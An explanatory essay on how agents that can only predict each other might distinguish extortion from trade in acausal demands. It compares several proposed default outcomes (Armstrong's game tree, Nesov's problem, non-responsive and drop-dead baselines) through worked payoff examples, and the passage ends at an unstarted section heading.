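# Default outcomes for telling extortion from trade between agents that share no status quo

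## What is an acausal demand, and why does it need a default outcome?

An acausal demand is a demand between two agents that cannot communicate or physically influence each other. It works only because they predict each other. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how rational agents should choose, and in particular from work on agents that might cooperate, bargain or threaten across distances no signal can cross. One agent, the demander, acts differently depending on whether the other, the target, gives it something. The target must decide whether to comply.

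Some decision theorists want an artificial agent to refuse extortion but still accept trade. To tell the two apart, the usual test compares the demand with a default outcome, or baseline, which is roughly what would have happened otherwise. A baker who wants money for bread and a robber who wants money for not shooting both leave a customer to choose between paying and something worse. People can easily tell these cases apart because they know what the customer's situation was before the robber arrived. Two agents that have never met and never will have no such earlier situation to use as a baseline.

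### How a prediction can stand in for a message

In an ordinary demand, the target learns from a message what the demander will do if the target complies or refuses. The demander then learns the target's choice from the reply. Accurate enough predictions can replace both messages. Suppose the target can work out, from the demander's goals and way of reasoning, that the demander will run some harmful process if it expects refusal but not if it expects compliance. Suppose the demander can also work out what the target will do once it has realised this. Then what the target should expect from the demander depends on the target's own choice, even though neither has sent a message.

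The textbook example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers two artificial agents that play it with identical source code. Neither can affect the other, but each one's choice is strong evidence of the other's. Evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by what they are evidence for, therefore recommends cooperating. So does functional decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a procedure that other agents may also be running or modelling. An agent that counts only the physical effects of its actions will defect, and such an agent also has no reason to respond to an acausal demand.

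The agents need not be copies of each other. In acausal trade, agents with different goals reach a bargain by simulating each other. Because a simulation of an agent that is simulating its simulator might never end, some writers have the agents prove things about each other instead. In evidential cooperation in large worlds, the subject of Treutlein's report, the agents rely on a similarity between their decision procedures rather than on simulation. Treutlein sees no principled line between the two, though he thinks humans might manage evidential cooperation, while acausal trade is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. Acausal demands are still theoretical for now.

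A target can comply with a demand from an agent it cannot reach by doing something in its own part of the universe that the demander cares about. Treutlein's agents have preferences about what happens in regions they will never visit, so each can benefit another by using resources in its own region. The demander can likewise harm the target by running a process in its own region that the target objects to.

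A predictor may have already decided how to act based on what it expects an agent to do. An agent that hopes to influence it therefore has to consider its whole policy, a rule that fixes in advance what it does in every situation it might face. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, describes how prediction complicates extortion. A demander that foresees refusal has no reason to threaten, but a target that foresees that the demander would carry out the threat is more inclined to give in. Perfect foresight on both sides does not obviously settle which of them prevails. If the two can read each other's source code, the target might refuse so reliably that the demander gives up, but it is just as plausible, at first sight, that the demander commits itself so reliably that the target gives in.

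### Extortion, trade and the point of no agreement

Write c for the target's payoff if it complies, r for its payoff if it refuses, and d for its payoff in the default outcome. A demand has a grip on the target only if c is greater than r. It is extortion if c is less than d, so that the target ends up worse off than the default even by complying. It is trade if c is greater than d. Once the demander has got a grip, r plays no further part, which means that the size of the threatened harm cannot decide the classification. (A demand can also mix the two, with d lying between r and c: complying brings a gain over the default and refusing brings a loss. On the definition above this is trade, though a target might reasonably resent it.)

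*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys everything Bob has but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 from him not to press it. If Bob pays, she has $11,000 and he has $9,000. If he refuses and she presses it, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. Paying leaves Alice $1,500 and Bob $9,000 better off than if she presses the button, but it leaves Bob $1,000 worse off than if she had left the button alone and demanded nothing. The essay therefore treats the payoff structure of extortion as equivalent to that of bargaining over gains from trade, and describes the best attempts to separate them as relying on a "vague notion" of a default option. It suggests that the default might be what an agent would have done if it were just maximising its own utility, but doesn't claim that this settles the matter.

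*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notion. It describes an attempt to make agents built on language models respond to threats in a way that limits the damage if somebody carries a threat out. It models a threat as an action that harms the agent's owner and that the other party would "otherwise not be interested in", such as spending $100 on a marketing campaign against the owner's business. Whether an action fits this model therefore depends on what the other party would do if it were not making a threat. A competitor that wanted to run those advertisements anyway, to win customers, would give up something it valued by agreeing not to, and a fee for doing so might be an ordinary commercial settlement.

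In bargaining theory, economists use a more formal version of the default called the disagreement point, which is the payoffs the parties receive if they reach no agreement. The best-known rule for picking an agreement, the Nash bargaining solution, selects the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point. For two parties with payoffs x₁ and x₂ and disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂, it maximises (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂).

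Treutlein describes two agents who care about what happens in both their regions. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's goals gives her 1 unit of utility. Spending on Bob's goals has diminishing returns: x units spent in one region give him √(2x). If each spends only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. With that as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is for Alice to spend about 8.15 of her units on her own goals and for Bob to spend about 3.15 of his on hers. Alice then gets roughly 11.3 and Bob roughly 3.85, so both gain.

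The calculation needs a disagreement point, and Treutlein has difficulty identifying one. Distant agents cooperate without actually negotiating, so talks never break down and there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they did. One natural candidate is that each agent would look after its own goals. Another is the threat point, which arises when each party chooses its fallback action to improve its bargaining position. Treutlein thinks it reasonable that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and so should not measure their gains from a fallback the other side has adopted as a threat. But an agent can only leave threats out of the disagreement point if it already knows which fallbacks are threats, and Treutlein concedes in a footnote that the line between extortion and fair trade depends on some assignment of a default outcome.

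### Armstrong's game tree

For that concession Treutlein cites Stuart Armstrong, who has written at length on acausal trade and who drew the structure of extortion as a small game tree. The demander moves first. It can let the default happen, or it can make a threat. If it threatens, the target surrenders or resists. If the target resists, the demander carries out the threat or backs down. Armstrong then puts conditions on the payoffs:

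- Surrender is the best outcome for the demander, since otherwise the threat has no point.
- Surrender is worse for the target than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the demander than backing down, and worse than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the target than the default.

When the first three are in place, the demander has made a true threat, and the fourth makes it extortion. Armstrong keeps the fourth separate because threats are also common in honest commerce, where each side in a negotiation implicitly threatens to walk away. In his account, a threat is extortion when the target would have much preferred a demander unable to make credible threats at all, and the demander had no reason to threaten except to force a surrender. He does not mean the label as a moral verdict. Depending on where one puts the default, many boycotts of the American civil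 rights movement count as extortion, even though they were used to obtain fair treatment.

All four conditions involve a comparison with the default, and Armstrong uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to show how badly people disagree about what the default is. The Americans thought it was obviously a Cuba without nuclear missiles, and that the Soviet Union was recklessly violating it. The Soviets thought the default was that a country may station missiles on its allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Once the American blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default seemed to be nuclear war, and compared with that, practically nothing either side demanded could count as extortion.

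A pay dispute has the same structure, with lower stakes. Management wants to cut wages. The union says this would break the company's long-standing policy of decent pay. Management replies that the true default is a profitable company, and that wages should be expected to fall in a declining industry. If the two sides then negotiate the outline of an understanding, it is unclear whether that outline becomes the default for the next round.

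In the oddest of Armstrong's examples, two people are negotiating to exchange water for food, and both will die if they fail to agree. If death is the default, almost any bargain counts as a trade, even one in which the person with food hands over nearly everything for a few mouthfuls of water. Yet neither wants to die, and both know that this outcome will never realistically occur. If the default is instead an exchange just large enough to keep both alive, someone who holds out for more by threatening to let both die looks like an extortioner. Armstrong leaves open whether an outcome that will not happen can serve as a default.

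He concludes from these disputes that defaults come largely from norms, explicit or unspoken, and that having some known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust to a default once they know it. That is sound advice for unions and managers, but it depends on a community in which a default can become known.

### Nesov's problem

Vladimir Nesov, another writer on decision theory, had put the difficulty more abstractly in 2010. He started from the natural account of extortion, which he called blackmail. In this account, another agent's decision leaves the target with two options that are both worse than the default, one of which is better for the demander. If the default is instead worse than both options, the target faces the same choice with the same payoffs, but the situation is ordinary bargaining. The target therefore cannot tell extortion from bargaining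 by the options alone. It also cannot observe whether the default is better or worse than the options, because the default was the outcome without the demand, and the demand already exists.

An agent has to distinguish extortion from trade. If it rejects both, it loses the benefits of trade, and if it accepts both, it treats refraining from harm as if it were doing good and ends up paying people not to blow up its car. Nesov suspected that "blackmail" does not name a simple property of a decision problem. He hypothesized that an offer feels like blackmail when the mind has already concluded, by some process it does not understand, that it should not cooperate. If he is right, a rule against giving in to blackmail leaves the hard part of the decision, identifying what counts as blackmail, to intuition.

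People often reason about events that failed to occur, and one might object that the default is just such an event, since the demander was free not to make the demand. Nesov raised a harder case in discussion, in which the demander is a deterministic program. Given the program and its inputs, it makes the demand, and the statement that it does not is false in the way a wrong sum is false. To work out what would have followed from a false statement, an agent needs a rule for deciding which other facts to hold fixed, and the available options do not include one. As a practical workaround, another participant proposed comparing the target's prospects just before the demand arrives with its prospects just after. This works well enough for a robbery, but an acausal demand never arrives. The target works it out by thinking, and there may be no earlier moment at which the demander's policy was different.

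### Three demands with the same options

A few numerical cases make the problem easier to handle. Each pair of payoffs lists the target's first and the demander's second. If nothing happens, both get 0. If the target complies, it loses 4 and the demander gains 6. If the target refuses, the demander runs a process that leaves the target 10 worse off. The cases differ in the demander's payoff from running it.

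| Case | Nothing happens | Target pays | Target refuses | What the process does for the demander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-use | (0, 0) | (−4, 6) | (−10, 3) | Earns it 3, whatever the target feels |
| Pressure | (0, 0) | (−4, 6) | (−10, −1) | Costs it 1 |
| Spite | (0, 0) | (−4, 6) | (−10, 3) | Earns it 3, only because the target minds |

The own-use demander could be running a factory whose waste destroys something the target values. The pressure demander could build the same factory at a loss, just so that it can offer to stop. The spite demander enjoys the target's distress. In all three cases the target chooses between −4 and −10, so a target that considers only its own options will always meet the demand.

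A demand counts as extortion if the target's default payoff is above −4, its payoff from paying, and as trade if the default payoff is below −4. All three demands are therefore extortion if the default is that nothing happens, which gives the target 0, and trade if the default is that the demander runs the process, which gives the target −10. The result of the bargaining formula also depends on the default. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), paying leaves the target worse off than disagreement would, so the parties have nothing to agree on. With a disagreement point of (−10, 3), as in the own-use case, the same payment gains the target 6 and the demander 3, so both have good reason to agree.

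Most people would want to treat the cases differently, and Armstrong's conditions partly explain why. If "nothing happens" is the default, and a demander that backs down also leaves both parties at 0, the pressure case meets all four conditions. The own-use case fails the third, because the demander gets 3 by running the process and would get nothing by holding off. This demander had no reason to leave the process idle, which suggests that "nothing happens" was the wrong default for it. But the spite case fails the third condition with the same numbers, and few people would say that a demander who enjoys hurting the target is therefore selling it a service. Separating spite from own-use requires knowing why the demander gets 3, which can't be determined from the payoffs alone.

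### Why custom and history cannot settle it

Neighbours who disagree about a default can fall back on property law, past dealings, or what people in their position usually do. Distant agents share no law, have no past dealings, and have never observed each other's habits. They also won't interact later. Armstrong's note *“Fully” acausal trade* distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself in the next room from one against a copy in the next universe. The copies in adjoining rooms will interact after they decide, and one reader of the note argued that considerations of this later contact dominate the case, so it is mostly not acausal. Copies in different universes will never interact, and Armstrong reserves "fully acausal" for that situation. Fully acausal agents cannot complain, retaliate, or agree on a better rule for next time.

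Reputation, which does much to help people tell extortion from trade, is missing as well. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a target known to give in to extortion attracts more extortion, while one known to accept fair offers attracts more offers. Armstrong's 2020 post *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* makes a related argument about the demander's side. An extortioner with twenty victims may welcome one who resists, because carrying out that threat keeps the other nineteen in line. A negotiator who wrecks a deal to get better terms, which is what he means by brinkmanship, gets fewer and worse offers from the other nineteen potential partners. Without an audience, this difference disappears. His example is the Cold War, in which the United States and the Soviet Union had no rivals of comparable power to impress. He writes that extortion and brinkmanship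 are essentially the same thing in such a contest, "with no clear default state". Two isolated predictors lack even the embassies and shared past that the superpowers had.

Complete isolation is a simplification. In a large enough universe, many agents might be modelling the same demander, which would make them a kind of audience. But they could punish extortion and reward trade only if they agreed on which is which.

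Distant agents could still converge on a default by reasoning. Treutlein hopes that, in bargaining, a solution that follows from a few plausible axioms might serve as a Schelling point, an option that each agent picks because it expects the others to pick it. Each agent would likewise have to be able to derive the default alone, from what it can work out about the other, and expect the other to derive the same one. Proposed defaults are based on what the demander would do to an agent that does not respond, what would happen if one party did not exist, or what prior beliefs or equilibrium play predict. Another approach drops the default and compares how the target fares under different policies of its own.

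Two agents that infer different defaults can both end up worse off. Suppose that in the own-use case, the demander treats running its process as the default and sees the payment as fair compensation for shutting it down. The target treats "nothing happens" as the default, concludes that the demand is extortion, and refuses on principle. The demander then runs the process, and they end at (−10, 3), although (−4, 6) was available and better for both.

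## What would the demander do to an agent that does not respond?

The own-use demander benefits from running the process that hurts the target, while the pressure demander loses by running it. This suggests that we can tell extortion from trade without an agreed default by checking whether carrying out the threat would hurt the demander. This test works in simple cases. Its failures in other cases suggest a more careful version, which compares the demand with what the demander would do to an agent that does not respond to incentives.

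### Harm at the demander's own expense

A commenter writing as FAWS described this own-cost test in Nesov's 2010 discussion thread *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*. The demander has a harsh act and a mild act, and announces that it will choose the mild one only if the target gives it something. FAWS assumes that neither side's preference between these two acts depends on what the target does. In both offers and blackmail, the target would rather not give anything, but prefers giving and getting the mild act to refusing and getting the harsh one. The demander also prefers the deal to no deal. The two cases differ only in which act the demander prefers, ignoring the gift. Someone making an offer prefers the harsh act, as a baker would rather keep a loaf than give it away, while a blackmailer prefers the mild act, as most robbers would rather not shoot. FAWS pointed out that the test doesn't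 refer to a default.

Another commenter, wedrifid, put the idea in bargaining terms. A threat is an act that the demander chooses in order to influence the target, and that leaves the demander worse off than its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (the best it could do without a deal). This definition covers the pressure demander but not the own-use demander.

However, the test is too broad. It counts a law against theft as blackmail, because prisons cost money and a state imprisons thieves partly to influence what people do. FAWS was not sure this was a problem, but suggested calling all such demands threats and reserving "blackmail" for threats that social conventions do not legitimise. That definition relies on social conventions, which distant agents do not share. Someone else suggested that blackmail involves unprovoked harm, but whether a harm is unprovoked depends on what each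 side was entitled to beforehand.

The test also misses cases. Larks, another participant, imagined someone who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 to leave one alone. He would enjoy blowing up the car, so his demand isn't a threat under this test, and neither is the spite demander's. A less violent version appears in *Semi-open thread: blackmail*, a collection of borderline cases that Armstrong started in 2013. A baron holds compromising letters from a countess, and a tabloid has offered him $100,000 for them. Because he and the countess are friends, he offers to sell them to her for $50,000. He would make less money by selling to her, but the participant who invented the case thought that people would ordinarily still call it blackmail.

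The same participant saw a reason for game theorists to depart from ordinary usage here. If publishing the letters would cost the baron money, the countess could discourage him by committing never to buy them. But if he already has a better buyer, no commitment of hers will discourage him. Another contributor to the thread said cost had seemed important because it is "simply a proxy" for the fact that the demander would not otherwise do the harmful thing.

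### Changing what the demander believes

In *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a commenter called MBlume proposed that the default is what the other player would do if it did not model the target as "an agent capable of responding to incentives", but admitted that this was not quite rigorous. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later replied to Armstrong's game tree with a similar proposal, that the default is what would happen if the demander did not think that extortion or trade was possible. Norms then matter only through their effect on what the demander would do in that situation.

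Both proposals are versions of the non-responsive baseline, which can be written as a formula. Let t be the target's action and a the demander's, and let T(t, a) and D(t, a) be their payoffs. Choose an action t₀ for the target and hold it fixed. The demander's best reply, a₀, is the action that maximises D(t₀, a). The target's default payoff is then

d = T(t₀, a₀).

Comparing d with c, the target's payoff from complying, then classifies the demand as before. For the three cases, the natural choice of t₀ is not paying:

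| Case | Demander's payoff from running the process | Demander's payoff from leaving it off | Target's default payoff | Target's payoff from paying | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-use | 3 | 0 | −10 | −4 | Trade |
| Pressure | −1 | 0 | 0 | −4 | Extortion |
| Spite | 3 | 0 | −10 | −4 | Trade |

The own-cost test gives the same results, as it must under FAWS's assumption. If the demander's preference between its two acts does not depend on the target, its best reply to a fixed refusal is the act it already prefers.

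The own-cost test and the no-response baseline can disagree when the demander has more options. Suppose a demander can run the process at full power, which costs the target 10 and earns the demander 1, or at half power, which costs the target 5 and earns the demander 2. The demander threatens full power unless the target pays 4. The own-cost test classifies this as a threat because full power earns the demander less than half power. But if the target would not respond, the demander would choose half power, so the target's default is −5, and paying leaves it slightly better off at −4. The demand is therefore a trade with a threat attached, and the target would have suffered 5 of the threatened 10 anyway.

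Calling the spite demander a trader is uncomfortable, but the target can learn from it that refusing deters nothing. This demander will run the process against anyone it expects to refuse, however firmly they refuse. Christiano also suggests comparing how known payers and known refusers fare, and here too the payers would do better. MBlume saw the danger that this gives demanders a reason to start enjoying other people's distress.

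The baseline also partly answers Nesov's case of the deterministic program. The program takes a model of the target as an input, so it makes sense to ask what the same program would do with a different input. Christiano similarly argued that the relevant counterfactual concerns the target's behaviour, or other people's beliefs about it, rather than whether the demander might have decided differently.

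A distant target could attempt this calculation on its own. It would take its model of the demander, replace the demander's model of the target with an agent that does not respond, and work out what the demander would then do. This fails if the demander has no separate model of the target, for instance if it proves theorems directly about the target's source code. Armstrong thought that Christiano had defined the default well, but warned that evaluating it honestly could be difficult.

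### One immovable target or a world of them

MBlume changes what the demander believes about a single target, while Christiano's wording can cover every target. The difference matters when other targets can see what the demander does. Suppose Armstrong's extortioner, which has twenty victims, has the same payoffs as the pressure demander. It loses 1 by carrying out a threat, but if this keeps even one other victim paying 6, it gains 5 overall. It would therefore run the process against a victim it knew it could not influence. On MBlume's version, the default for that victim is −10, so large-scale extortion counts as trade. If the demander instead believed that it could influence no victim, as Christiano's wording allows, it would leave the process off, the default would be 0, and the demand would be extortion.

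Christiano's version handles this case better, but it brings back the problem with lawful punishment. Courts punish incorrigible thieves partly to deter everyone else. If nobody could be deterred, a state would lock up only the people it had other reasons to confine. For a would-be thief outside that group, the default is to steal and keep the proceeds. Obeying the law leaves this person worse off than the default, so the law is extortion under Christiano's version.

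*Factors of extortion scenarios* discusses a similar case, laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. If a pure egoist would not help by default, punishing the failure is technically extortion, though the essay says one could also interpret the arrangement as trade. It suggests that people see such laws as legitimate because the average person gains from them. That may be a good reason to tolerate some demands that count as extortion under this baseline, but it doesn't change what the egoist would have done by default.

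### The drowning child

Larks also gave the example that best shows what the baseline measures. A child is drowning in a pond, and a bystander offers to pull him out for $1,000. This seemed like blackmail to Larks, even though the bystander did not put the child in the water and would only be standing still. MBlume replied that it depends on what the bystander would do if payment were out of the question. Larks would save the child anyway, so a demand from Larks would be blackmail. The same demand would be trade if it came from Clippy, an imaginary AI that cares only about paperclips, because Clippy would otherwise let the child drown.

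Suppose the parent loses 100 if the child drowns and 10 by paying, and the bystander loses 1 by wading in. A decent bystander values the child's survival at 20, and an indifferent one at 0. If the parent won't pay regardless of what the bystander does, the decent bystander gets 19 from a rescue and 0 from standing still, so the child lives and the parent's default is 0. Paying would leave the parent at −10, which is worse than the default, so the demand is extortion. The indifferent bystander would lose 1 by wading in, so the child drowns and the parent's default is −100. Paying would then leave the parent 90 better off than the default, which makes it a very good trade.

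The kinder bystander therefore counts as the extortioner. Many people would reject this, and one participant in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* took the default to be saving the child because that is what someone should do. Both bystanders would then be extorting the parent, and so would anyone who demanded payment for food from a family too poor to buy it. This is reasonable as a moral judgement, but it is less help to the parent, who needs to know that the kinder bystander will save the child even if refused, while the indifferent one will let the child die.

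Custom and the non-responsive baseline can also give different results for household chores. In an example from *Semi-open thread: blackmail*, one partner normally does the laundry but announces that they won't do it unless the other does the dishes. The participant who proposed the example considered this blackmail, because custom makes the laundry that partner's job. Another thought it was closer to theft, since the partner gains directly from skipping the laundry. If the partner would have skipped the laundry anyway, the baseline is that it doesn't get done, and the announcement is an offer to trade.

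### What counts as not responding?

Will Sawin objected to MBlume that an agent incapable of responding to incentives is not well defined, and asked whether it responds to a random number generator or to pie. Nesov asked which of the parent's options counted as not responding. He suggested that the parent might give away $1,000 by default, which seems to require the least effort because the child then survives. He also asked how anyone would measure effort.

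In the formula, this is the problem of choosing t₀. It arose again in *Semi-open thread: blackmail*, where a builder has agreed to make a car for £100 under a contract that does not mention colour. Black paint costs £1 and green paint £150, and the buyer much prefers black. The builder then threatens to paint the car green unless the buyer pays another £10. One participant called this blackmail, because the builder would have no motive to use green paint if the buyer were a rock. Someone replied that defining a rock is much like defining the status quo, and asked about an automated rock that answers every such threat by offering £10.

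Incentives cannot change the automated rock's programming either, but the builder does best by threatening it and collecting the money. The default is then a black car for £110, the same outcome the buyer gets by complying. Because this default already includes the payment, comparing the two no longer detects the blackmail. Holding the target's action fixed, rather than its policy, avoids this problem, but one still has to choose which action to fix, and that choice can change the verdict.

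Suppose that the demander wants a material that the target can supply, and that the demander's own process also produces it. If the demander gets the material from both sources, it has to dispose of an expensive surplus. The payoffs, with the target's first, are:

| | Process off | Process running |
|---|---|---|
| Target does not pay | (0, 0) | (−10, 3) |
| Target pays | (−4, 6) | (−14, 1) |

If the target complies, the demander will leave the process off, so the target gets −4. A target can be unresponsive in at least three ways.

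- It never pays. The demander gets 3 by running the process and 0 by leaving it off, so it runs the process. The default is −10 and the demand is trade.
- It always pays. The demander gets 6 by leaving the process off and 1 by running it. The default is −4, the same as complying, so the demand is neither trade nor extortion.
- It pays if a coin lands heads. The demander expects 2 from running the process, the average of 3 and 1, and 3 from leaving it off, the average of 0 and 6. It leaves the process off. The target's default is the average of 0 and −4, which is −2, and the demand is extortion.

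The coin need not be fair. If the target pays with probability p, running the process is worth 3 − 2p to the demander and leaving it off is worth 6p. The demand is trade when p is below 3/8 and extortion when p is strictly between 3/8 and 1. None of these targets responds to incentives, so Sawin's objection is correct as it stands.

Assuming that the target always pays is a poor way to detect extortion. Under that assumption, a demand can count as extortion only if the demander would treat a guaranteed payer better than it promises to. Even the pressure demander's demand, the clearest case of extortion, would not count, because the demander would take the payment and leave the process off, as it promised. The coin has a milder version of the same fault, because it includes half a payment in the default.

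A more natural rule is to fix the target's action as whatever it would do for its own reasons if it could not affect the demander. In the table above, not paying is better for the target whether the process is off (0 against −4) or running (−10 against −14), so the rule selects not paying and the demand counts as trade. Christiano's wording suggests this rule, since a target that could not make a deal would have no reason to pay. The rule also excludes giving away $1,000 as the default for Nesov's parent, unless the parent wanted to give the money away anyway.

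Haggling is harder to classify because the result depends on which fixed action the buyer is assumed to take. Suppose a seller values a chicken at $2, a buyer values it at $8, and the seller demands $5. If the buyer's fixed action is to offer nothing, the seller keeps the chicken, the buyer's default gain is 0, and paying $5 for a gain of $3 is trade. If the buyer's fixed action is to offer $3 and no more, the seller does best to accept. The buyer's default gain is then $5, and the demand for the higher price is extortion. One participant in *Semi-open thread: blackmail* accepted a similar conclusion, that withholding a chicken one really wants to hand over, in the hope of getting $5 for it, is blackmail. By that standard, much ordinary bargaining would be extortion too. Christiano's wording doesn't specify whether the seller is to regard every sale as impossible or only a sale at more than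 $3.

In other cases, the target's own best action depends on what the demander does. Armstrong's thread includes two siblings whose mother is trapped in the desert and will die unless one of them stays to shade her. Both want to leave for Olympos, and one leaves first, knowing that the other will feel forced to stay. Suppose the mother's survival is worth 10 to each sibling and Olympos is worth 5. If we assume the sibling left behind would stay whatever the other did, the other does best to leave, and the default for the sibling left behind is 10, the same as the actual outcome. If we assume the sibling left behind would go whatever the other did, the other does best to stay, and the default is 15. The early departure makes the sibling left behind worse off than the default only under the second assumption. Neither assumption is a more natural way of not responding, because each sibling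 wants to go if the other stays and to stay if the other goes.

A rock also differs from a stubborn person in that it doesn't mind what happens to it, and this changes the verdict on the spite demander. That demander earns 3 from the process only because the target minds. If it thought the target was a rock, it would gain nothing from the process and would leave it off if running it had any downside. Scoring that outcome by the real target's feelings gives a default of 0, so the demand is extortion. The own-use and pressure verdicts don't change, and all three verdicts now match what most people would expect.

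Removing the target's feelings also causes a problem, because kindness depends on them as much as spite does. Suppose a man would gladly carry his elderly neighbour's shopping for nothing, but discovers that she would pay £10 and refuses to help without it. If he believed she could not pay but still needed the help, he would carry the bags, so his demand is extortion, but if he believed she was a rock, he would not bother, so the same demand is trade. A definition of "non-responsive" that removes the target's feelings therefore wrongly classes this man as a trader, just as one that keeps them wrongly classes the sadist as a trader.

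### Threats and rain

A commenter argued that one could describe the need to carry an umbrella as a threat from the rain, and could reason about rain and threats in the same way. Christiano replied that people make threats because they expect the target to change its behaviour, whereas rain falls whether or not anyone would respond with an umbrella.

Suppose a walker's payoff is −10 for getting soaked and −4 for carrying an umbrella, the same two payoffs the target faces in the three numerical cases. The rain would fall even if the walker refused to carry an umbrella, so the default is −10 and the umbrella is an improvement. The own-use demander resembles the rain because it would run its process even against a target that would not respond. Only its willingness to stop depends on how it expects the target to respond. For the pressure demander, the harm itself depends on that expectation,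 so it would not harm a target that it knew would not respond.

The two can look identical in the target's records. Christiano made the comparison while discussing reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to repeat whatever has been rewarded. Suppose an attacker asks such a program for $100 on ten occasions and, whenever it doesn't pay, spends $500 on an attack that costs the program $150. The program learns that paying is cheaper. If it refuses only once, as an experiment, the attacker collects $900, spends $500 and keeps $400. If the program never paid, the attacker would lose $500 on every attack and would have no reason to attack. The non-responsive baseline therefore contains no attacks, which makes the demand extortion. But the program has learned only that it loses money when it doesn't pay, much as a walker learns that going out without an umbrella means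 getting wet.

To apply the baseline, the program would need to know why the harm would occur. An acausal target has no record of past attacks, but it can predict harm only by modelling the demander, so it already has a theory of why the harm would occur. An error in that theory can make its verdict wrong. If it mistakes a pressure demander for an own-use one, it will put the default at −10 instead of 0 and pay 4 for protection from a process that nobody would have run against an agent known to refuse.

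## What would happen if one of the agents did not exist, or they had never made contact?

Another way to find the default is to work out what would happen if something were removed from the world. Suppose a man plays loud music and offers to turn it down if the woman next door pays him $10. This looks like a trade if he simply loves loud music, but like extortion if he plays it so that people will pay him to stop. Either way, she can put up with the noise or pay $10 for silence. The contributor to an online discussion who came up with this example explained the difference by comparing a world where the two can make a deal with one where they can't. In the second world, a man who loves loud music would still play it, but a man who only wants to be paid to stop would have no reason to.

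This comparison removes only the deal. We could instead remove the woman and ask what the man would do if the house next door were empty. That gives the same answers, since the music lover would keep playing and the other man would stop. But if we remove the man, his house is silent in both cases. The woman then ends up $10 worse off than in the default whichever man she pays, so even the music lover counts as an extortioner.

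People often confuse these comparisons. One reply to Armstrong's game tree proposed that a target can recognise extortion by asking whether it regrets the other party's presence in its life. People don't regret meeting a trader who sells them something they badly need, but they do regret meeting someone who puts them in a bad situation and then sells them relief. An insurer may describe a house fire vividly, but a protection racket must be able to start one. The regret test works for these two, but it gives two results for the music lover. The woman wishes he had never moved in, but since he has, she is glad they can make a deal.

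A third neighbour might play music only because he enjoys annoying her. He would keep playing if she had no way to pay him, but he would stop if her house were empty.

### The three cases under each absence

These neighbours correspond to the own-use, pressure and spite demanders. Paying gives the target −4 in every case, and its default payoff depends on what one removes:

| Case | No target | No demander | No possible deal |
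|---|---|---|---|
| Own-use | −10, trade | 0, extortion | −10, trade |
| Pressure | 0, extortion | 0, extortion | 0, extortion |
| Spite | 0, extortion | 0, extortion | −10, trade |

If no deal is possible, the verdicts are the same as under the non-responsive baseline, because the demander again expects nothing from the target. A missing target differs from a non-responsive one when the demander acts out of spite. A target that never pays still minds the process, but a missing target, like a rock, gives the spiteful demander nothing to enjoy.

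The "no target" column comes closest to what most people would say about the three cases, but it is the hardest of the three columns to define.

### Taking away the demander

*Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness* (Wysocki, 2024) reconstructs two of these comparisons, which the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick used in 1974 to explain what is wrong with blackmail. Someone who buys a good is better off than if the seller had never existed, but someone who pays another person not to harm him is no better off than if that person had never existed. The economist Murray Rothbard called this the "drop-dead condition".

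By itself, the condition is very broad. Wysocki applies it to a businessman who demands $1,000 from a rival and will otherwise take all the rival's customers. The rival would keep those customers for free if the businessman died, so the demand meets the condition, even if the businessman was going to compete for them anyway. If a factory's smoke drifts over a neighbour's garden and the owner asks the neighbour to pay for a filter, that request meets the condition too. When the default is a world without the demander, asking for money to stop any harmful side effect counts as extortion, even if the demander wasn't thinking of the target when it caused the harm.

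Nozick therefore added a second condition, that the exchange only relieves the buyer of something that would not have threatened him if such exchanges were impossible. He called an exchange unproductive only if it met both conditions. Of the three demanders, only the pressure demander's exchange is unproductive. The other two would run the process anyway, so their exchanges meet the first condition but fail the second.

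The drop-dead condition matters more when the demander withholds help. Without the bystander, nobody would rescue the drowning child, so paying leaves the parent better off than the default. Under Nozick's pair of conditions, therefore, even the decent bystander is not an extortioner, though the same bystander was one under the non-responsive baseline. Removing the demander separates doing harm from failing to help, a distinction many people care about.

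The default also depends on what would replace the demander. Nozick noticed that if a particular blackmailer had not existed, somebody else might have found the same secret and asked for more. *Providing for Rights* (Hubin and Lambeth 1988) describes a cruel slave owner whose one competitor is even crueller and would own the slaves if the first man did not exist. The slaves would be worse off without their owner, so by this measure he has not worsened their situation. In the pressure case, suppose a second demander would have charged 7 where the actual one charges 4. The target's default is then −7, and the demand for 4 counts as a trade.

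Wysocki removes the blackmailer and stipulates that nobody else takes their place. This gives the right verdict, but the default is then a world built to isolate the blackmailer's contribution, not a prediction of what would have happened. Using it requires some reason for holding everything else in that world fixed.

Hubin and Lambeth also ask how long the absence should last. If it covers the demander's whole existence, a parent who treats a child terribly doesn't count as worsening the child's situation, because the child would not exist without the parent. If it covers only the moment of the act, ordinary competition looks suspect, since the loser of almost any contest would have done better if the winner had been absent. Distant agents can't use the shorter absence, because an acausal demand has no starting moment, so they are left with the longer one, which causes problems when agents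 have shared origins. If two agents run the same program, it is unclear whether removing one means removing a machine or removing the program, and with it the other agent.

Punishment is also a problem for this baseline. In another of Hubin and Lambeth's examples, a bounty hunter catches a fugitive whom nobody else would have found. The fugitive would be better off if the bounty hunter did not exist, though catching him may be permissible. Under this baseline, a bounty hunter who says "come quietly or I will use force" is extorting compliance, just as a state that deters thieves is under Christiano's version of the non-responsive baseline.

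### Taking away the target

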